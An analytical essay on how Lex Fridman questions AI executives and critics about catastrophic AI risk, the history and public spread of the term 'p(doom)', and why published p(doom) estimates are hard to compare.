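Amodei was the main guest on episode 452 in November 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he names the concentration and abuse of power as a major worry and calls it "very frightening". He also explains Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities. The company tests whether each new model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether it could do AI research on its own. If a model passes a threshold, stricter safety and security requirements apply.

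Fridman asked Amodei when he expected models to reach the next two levels of danger. Amodei said people at Anthropic hotly debated this, and the company was already preparing the security measures for the first level. This was a better question than asking for his p(doom), because listeners can later check a forecast about specific abilities and whether the company did what it promised.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, appeared on episode 494 in March 2026. Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked how long that would take. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He had noticed that the definition did not require the company to last. An AI agent might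 create a simple app that billions of people used briefly, he said, but 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia.

Fridman asked whether an AI could really run such a company, and said the statement would get a lot of people excited. He had told Pichai nine months earlier that superintelligence would presumably follow AGI quickly. Huang was using a much weaker definition of AGI, but his claim was still a natural opening to ask about danger. Fridman asked nothing about existential risk in the remaining half hour, which covered jobs, consciousness, death and hope. He could have put Amodei's warnings to Huang, as he had put Yudkowsky's to Altman.

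Fridman did press Huang about jobs. Huang said that "alarmist" predictions about AI replacing radiologists had scared people away from the profession, even though the number of radiologists had grown. He expected the number of programmers to grow too. Fridman replied that many people would still suffer when they lost their jobs, and that he didn't know what to do about their pain. Huang advised everyone to learn to use AI, which is useful for someone trying to keep a job but doesn't help much if the job disappears. Fridman agreed with him that a chatbot made a great life coach, and ended by telling him, "I can tell you're a great human being."

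### The critics

Journalists had complained about this style well before the Pichai interview. Elizabeth Lopatto wrote in The Verge in 2023 that Fridman had a following among the tech elite as a "softball interviewer". Ellen Huet of Bloomberg wrote in 2024 that technology executives see his show as a friendlier alternative to an adversarial interview with a journalist. Julia Black's 2023 profile in Business Insider described the podcast as a safe space for the "anti-woke tech elite" and noted that Fridman had the support of some very powerful people.

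If executives can choose their interviewer, a host who asks harder questions may lose guests to one who doesn't. This can matter even if Fridman is sincere, because he may like almost everyone he meets and executives may choose him for that reason.

Other critics were more concerned with politics. In The Atlantic in 2024, Helen Lewis wrote that Fridman lacked "even a thin veneer of journalistic detachment" and complained that he had let Donald Trump make false claims about an incident at Arlington National Cemetery. Fridman could have checked Trump's claims against the facts, but nobody can check Pichai's "pretty high" in the same way, so an interviewer has to ask what Pichai means and why he believes it.

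Nathan J. Robinson made a broader argument in Current Affairs in 2023. He thought Fridman seemed to sincerely want to understand people on the left as well as the right, but that by staying neutral he failed to challenge falsehoods and "toxic beliefs". On AI risk, Fridman isn't really neutral, since he is open about his optimism.

### The case for a friendly interview

Two of Fridman's colleagues at MIT defended him in The Boston Globe in 2024. Manolis Kellis, a professor there, called him a listener who is "there to learn" and isn't pushing an agenda or trying to seem smart. The physicist Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, thought Fridman worked at a higher intellectual level than many science journalists. In a technical interview, a host who knows the subject can ask about things that a general reporter would miss, but his knowledge also makes the questions he leaves out harder to excuse.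 Fridman knew the arguments about losing control of AI well enough to put them to Altman, so he could have put them to Pichai.

Fridman told Pichai that AI might take over the information-gathering part of podcasting, but that people would still enjoy hearing humans "struggle with the information". He had earlier told Altman he was afraid that "fear-mongering, clickbait journalism" would make OpenAI less open. Altman replied that such journalism seemed to bother Fridman more than it bothered him.

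Fridman's worry is reasonable, since an executive who expects a hostile interview will say as little as possible. The friendly setting may have helped draw out Pichai's remark about the underlying risk, which Fridman used in the episode's opening highlight. But executives have made striking admissions elsewhere, so it is hard to know how much the setting helped. Although he was more worried about accidental misuse in the short term, Altman told StrictlyVC that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", according to Fortune (2023). That is blunter than anything he said when Fridman asked him about Yudkowsky.

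Fridman at least asked Pichai and Altman about the risk that AI poses to human life, which other friendly hosts may not do. When Altman appeared on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, neither of them addressed warnings about that risk (Fortune, 2025).

### Counting the follow-ups

The table below counts Fridman's follow-ups and objections after a guest first answered a question about catastrophe, which is one way to test the charge. A follow-up is any further question or comment about the danger from AI before he changed the subject. An objection is a follow-up in which he gave a reason to doubt the answer. For Yampolskiy, the counts cover only the first six minutes, before the conversation turned to the loss of meaning.

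| Guest | Time on the question | Follow-ups | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 (Yudkowsky's case) | over 5 min | 2 | 1 |
| Altman, 2024 (losing control) | 1 min 27 s | 2 | 0 |
| Yampolskiy, 2024 (probability of doom) | 6 min 13 s | 5 | 3 |
| Pichai, 2025 (p(doom)) | 3 min 14 s | 0 | 0 |

The length of the exchanges doesn't explain why Fridman treated Pichai and Yampolskiy differently. Fridman followed up three times, once with an objection, within 3 minutes and 14 seconds of his first question to Yampolskiy. His treatment of Altman in 2024 was less one-sided than the totals suggest, because he followed up twice in 87 seconds, a faster rate than Yampolskiy faced. Fridman was curious about Altman's answer, but he didn't argue with it and soon dropped the subject.

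The count is small and incomplete. It leaves out Fridman's later return to alignment in the 2023 interview, which would improve his record with executives, and nearly all of the Yampolskiy interview, where Fridman raised many more objections. The Yampolskiy episode was entirely about risk, while Fridman also wanted to ask Pichai about his childhood, Google's products and the future of search, so nobody should expect the same number of questions about doom in both. But it is reasonable to expect one after an answer like Pichai's.

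Fridman may have gone easier on the executives because he agreed with them. He already shared Pichai's faith in people, whereas Yampolskiy's estimate of p(doom) was very far from his own. Deference to powerful people can't be the whole reason, because he also left the risk of doom until the last few minutes with Lambert and Raschka, neither of whom runs a major AI company. His trust in the "good people" at OpenAI suggests that personal acquaintance also played a part.

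Fridman could test answers he agrees with without becoming hostile. He could have asked Pichai, as he asked Yampolskiy, to imagine how his own view might be wrong. Pichai would then have had to say what might stop people from uniting in time.

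## How p(doom) became a public number, and Fridman's part in it

Fridman seems to have started asking guests about p(doom), a term he did not invent, only after newspapers had explained it to the public. He brought the question to a large audience and put it to people who run AI companies, but others did more to make the number famous.

### From a forum comment to the newspapers

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that programmer Tim Tyler posted on LessWrong in May 2009. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a community that tries to reason better and has long worried about AI. For more than a decade the term was shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers, who liked to put numbers on their beliefs and compare them. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the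 most good), compared the survey's results with about 15 earlier estimates. The commenter identified many of these only by surname, which was enough for that audience.

The number reached the press in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google that May and warned of the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, also began to warn the public, and in July told Australia's ABC News that he put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%. An ABC headline that month described p(doom) as a "dark in-joke" that could also be one of the most important questions facing humanity. Fast Company published a guide to calculating your own score. On 6 December Kevin Roose wrote about the "grim new A.I. metric" in The New York Times. Within a year the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard had named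 its record label after p(doom).

### When Fridman began to ask

Fridman's earliest known use of the term on his show was in episode 407, released on 29 December 2023, 23 days after Roose's article. His guest was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the AI hardware company Extropic. Under the name Beff Jezos, Verdon had promoted effective accelerationism, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman says that p(doom) is "fun to say, but not fun to experience", and asks for the probability that AI "eventually kills all or most humans". Verdon refuses to give one. Fridman also mentions a poll about p(doom) that he had posted the day before, in which respondents seemed split between thinking doom very likely and very unlikely.

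The timing suggests that Fridman picked up the term from the news, although he could have heard it from the researchers he knew. In March 2023 he had discussed with both Altman and Yudkowsky the possibility that AI would kill everyone, apparently without asking either for a number. So while p(doom) was becoming a public term, his show spread the arguments about doom more than the number. By June 2024, when he introduced Yampolskiy, he was already calling p(doom) "infamous". He asked Pichai for a figure in June 2025, and asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for one in an episode released on 23 July.

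### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

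Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views two days after it was published. Public broadcasters also covered the story. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) appeared the day after the post, and On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* followed ten days later.

Earlier warnings from inside the companies had not spread like this. Fortune (2026) counted at least four notable resignations or group statements over safety since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included some of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, all much better known than Coxon. One difference in September was that someone still in charge of safety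 research publicly agreed with the person who was leaving and gave a probability.

The probability was not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, that Musk had gone as high as 20%, and that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". AI researchers may say 10% to express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But few people would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety told them it had a 10% chance of crashing, and many heard Hubinger's estimate as that kind of warning. Some suspected a marketing ploy because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, although Coxon had denied in his post that it was one.

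### How much did Fridman spread the number?

The evidence for Fridman's influence includes his more than five million YouTube subscribers and the news coverage of Pichai's remark that the underlying risk was "pretty high". A widely used online list of 39 named people's p(doom) figures also includes Fridman's 10% and links to the Pichai transcript. The listing shows that people noticed his figure, but they may have learned about p(doom) elsewhere.

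The list is better evidence of who has been collecting the numbers. At least four come from *Doom Debates*, a podcast that its host, Liron Shapira, built around the question "What's Your P(Doom)?" In a February 2026 episode with the streamer Destiny, Shapira asked it within three minutes and again an hour later to find out whether Destiny had changed his mind. Fridman waited about 45 minutes to ask Pichai and almost two hours to ask Hassabis, and called the idea ridiculous both times. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have been on Fridman's show, but their entries rely on interviews by other people.

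Fridman probably had little influence on the events of September 2026. Coxon and Hubinger worked at companies where people had discussed p(doom) estimates for years. Coxon's post had about 30 times as many views in two days as Fridman has YouTube subscribers. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a view on X may last only a second and a Fridman interview lasts for hours. But Axios cited estimates from Hinton, Musk and Amodei as background to the panic, and did not mention Fridman.

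The order of events shows that Fridman didn't start the public conversation about p(doom), but not how many people first heard the term from him or whether his interviews made some of them more willing to take Hubinger seriously. Finding out would require surveying people about where they first heard it, or looking for jumps in online searches after his episodes that other news doesn't explain. Until then, it is reasonable to regard him as one of several people who helped spread a term already gaining popularity. He probably had the most influence on people who follow technology but don't read AI safety forums.

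### Why the figures are hard to compare

Fridman himself has asked about, or described, several different things under the name p(doom) or a close equivalent.

| Date | Occasion | What happens | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Question to Verdon | AI kills all or most humans | "Eventually" |
| June 2024 | Introduction to Yampolskiy | AGI kills all humans | None given |
| June 2024 | Question to Yampolskiy | Superintelligent AI destroys all human civilisation | 100 years, once Yampolskiy asked |
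| June 2025 | Question to Pichai | AGI and then ASI destroy all human civilisation | None given |
| July 2025 | Question to Hassabis | Human civilisation destroys itself | None given |

Civilisation could collapse and leave millions of people alive, so collapse should be more likely than extinction. The question to Hassabis didn't mention AI, so taken literally it would include a nuclear war in which AI played no part, though Hassabis answered as if it were about AI.

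People also disagree about whether losing control of the future counts as doom if everyone survives. In one of the *Quick polls on AGI doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of respondents said it didn't, though only 21 people answered. The definition can change a person's figure a great deal. Paul Christiano's p(doom) in 2023 could be listed as about 50%, his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, or as about 20%, his estimate of the chance of extinction.

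The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while Fridman's 10% covers no stated period. A 10% risk in every decade would compound to about 65% over a century. Hubinger may well think most of the danger falls in the next decade, in which case his figure for the century would be lower.

Some estimates also assume that someone builds the dangerous system. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, put the risk at 50% in October 2026 if people create superintelligence. Bengio's 20% estimate from 2023 instead factored in a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade. If all the danger he had in mind depended on AI reaching that level in that time, his figure would be 40% once such AI existed, which isn't far from Irving's.

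Estimates also differ in whether they account for what people will do about the danger. The developer of the voice-generation site 15.ai puts the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1% because he expects humanity to keep finding ways to intervene. Pichai's "pretty high" referred to the risk before people unite against it, so he and the developer could agree completely about the technology.

Hinton's own impression is that the risk is above 50%, but he lowers it to between 10% and 20% to account for other people's opinions. Axios reported only the lower estimate.

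Putting all these numbers in one column hides most of the differences between them. The online list gives Altman and Hassabis ">0%", which looks like a very low estimate but means only that they think there is some risk. It gives Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, 5% to 50% and dates that estimate May 2025, but the source it cites is a LessWrong discussion from 2011.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

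A survey avoids some of these problems because everyone answers the same question. In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. At least half of the researchers therefore put the risk at 5% or less, but the rest must have averaged at least 23.8% to produce that mean. Fridman's rough range for the engineers he talks to, 1% to 20%, includes both the median and the mean.

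AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and in journals, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey was the largest of its kind at the time. Some researchers objected that it leaned towards an alarmist view, and noted that part of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations that promote effective altruism. That funding is a reason to check the questions carefully, but it doesn't show that the answers were wrong.

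The wording of the questions is a more direct problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that apparently unimportant changes in wording affect people's answers. The organisation therefore asks some questions in several ways, reports the differences, and keeps the wording almost identical from one survey to the next. This makes changes over time easier to interpret, but it can't show which wording brings out what people really think. If small changes in wording can change specialists' answers, Fridman's changes from one interview to the next could affect his guests' answers too.

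The survey is also three years old, and what researchers thought in 2023 may be a poor guide to what they think now. AI has advanced greatly since then, and individual estimates can change quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20% to more than 80% in two years.

### The case against the number

In January 2024 Isaac King published an essay on LessWrong called "Stop talking about p(doom)". He complained that people don't specify which event they mean, over what period or under what conditions, so listeners can't tell what a figure means. In his view, giving a p(doom) is mostly a way to signal membership of the group that takes the risks of AI seriously. The reaction to Hubinger shows what can happen when people outside that group hear such an estimate, although his was clearer than most because he stated an event and a period.

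Verdon went further, telling Fridman that p(doom) was a "very sloppy calculation" because nobody can survey all possible futures. He said that evolution has made people quick to imagine frightening futures, and that small uncertainties in a complex system grow until prediction is hopeless. He added that anyone who could forecast the future that well would be rich from trading stocks.

This is a good argument against false precision, but it works equally well against confidence that things will be fine. Verdon did not apply it consistently, because a few minutes later he said that AI power becoming concentrated in a few hands was much more likely than the scenarios people take from science fiction, which is a judgement about probability even without a number.

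He also said he asks people who expect doom to describe each step that would lead to it and give each one a probability. This helps because a long story can sound more likely than it is. Five steps that each have a 50% chance, given the ones before, have only about a 3% chance of all happening. But there may be more than one route to catastrophe, so an unlikely step in one doesn't show that the total risk is low. With ten independent routes like this one, the chance that at least one leads to disaster would be about 27%.

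The psychologist Steven Pinker raised similar doubts in November 2026. He thinks the arguments of AI developers who fear extinction need far more scrutiny, according to *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), the page for a podcast episode with Pinker. The episode's topics include where "precise-sounding estimates" of extinction come from and whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. The second question matters more, because someone who changes their mind about it should also change their estimate of the risk.

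### The case for asking

Fridman answered Verdon by defending p(doom) "in a more philosophical sense, not a mathematical one". He meant that people can look at history, geopolitics, human nature and the record of nuclear weapons, and ask whether a powerful technology tends towards disaster. This modest defence fits a rough figure like his own 10%.

A better reason to ask for a number is that words are even vaguer. Pichai's "pretty high" could mean 5% or 50%, and listeners can't hold him to either. A rough figure also lets people see when someone has changed their mind, as Hendrycks did, and makes it harder to call a risk serious while treating it as negligible. Economists need such figures too. In their models, even a small risk of extinction would justify large spending on AI safety.

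The question can be useful even when the guest refuses to give a number. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said that a figure "would imply a level of precision that is not there". But he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably "non-negligible", and said there should probably be ten times more research into defining and addressing it. Fridman then asked whether he worried more about people misusing AI or about AGI itself. Hassabis thought the two were equally important but would arise over different timescales.

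People can't work out what to do from a p(doom) alone. Forlini criticised Coxon for alarming so many people without saying what they should do, and a more precise probability wouldn't have helped. Two people with the same p(doom) could disagree about a pause if one thought it would halve the risk and the other thought it would only let a rival get ahead. Asking guests how much their figure would change if the companies slowed down would bring out that disagreement.
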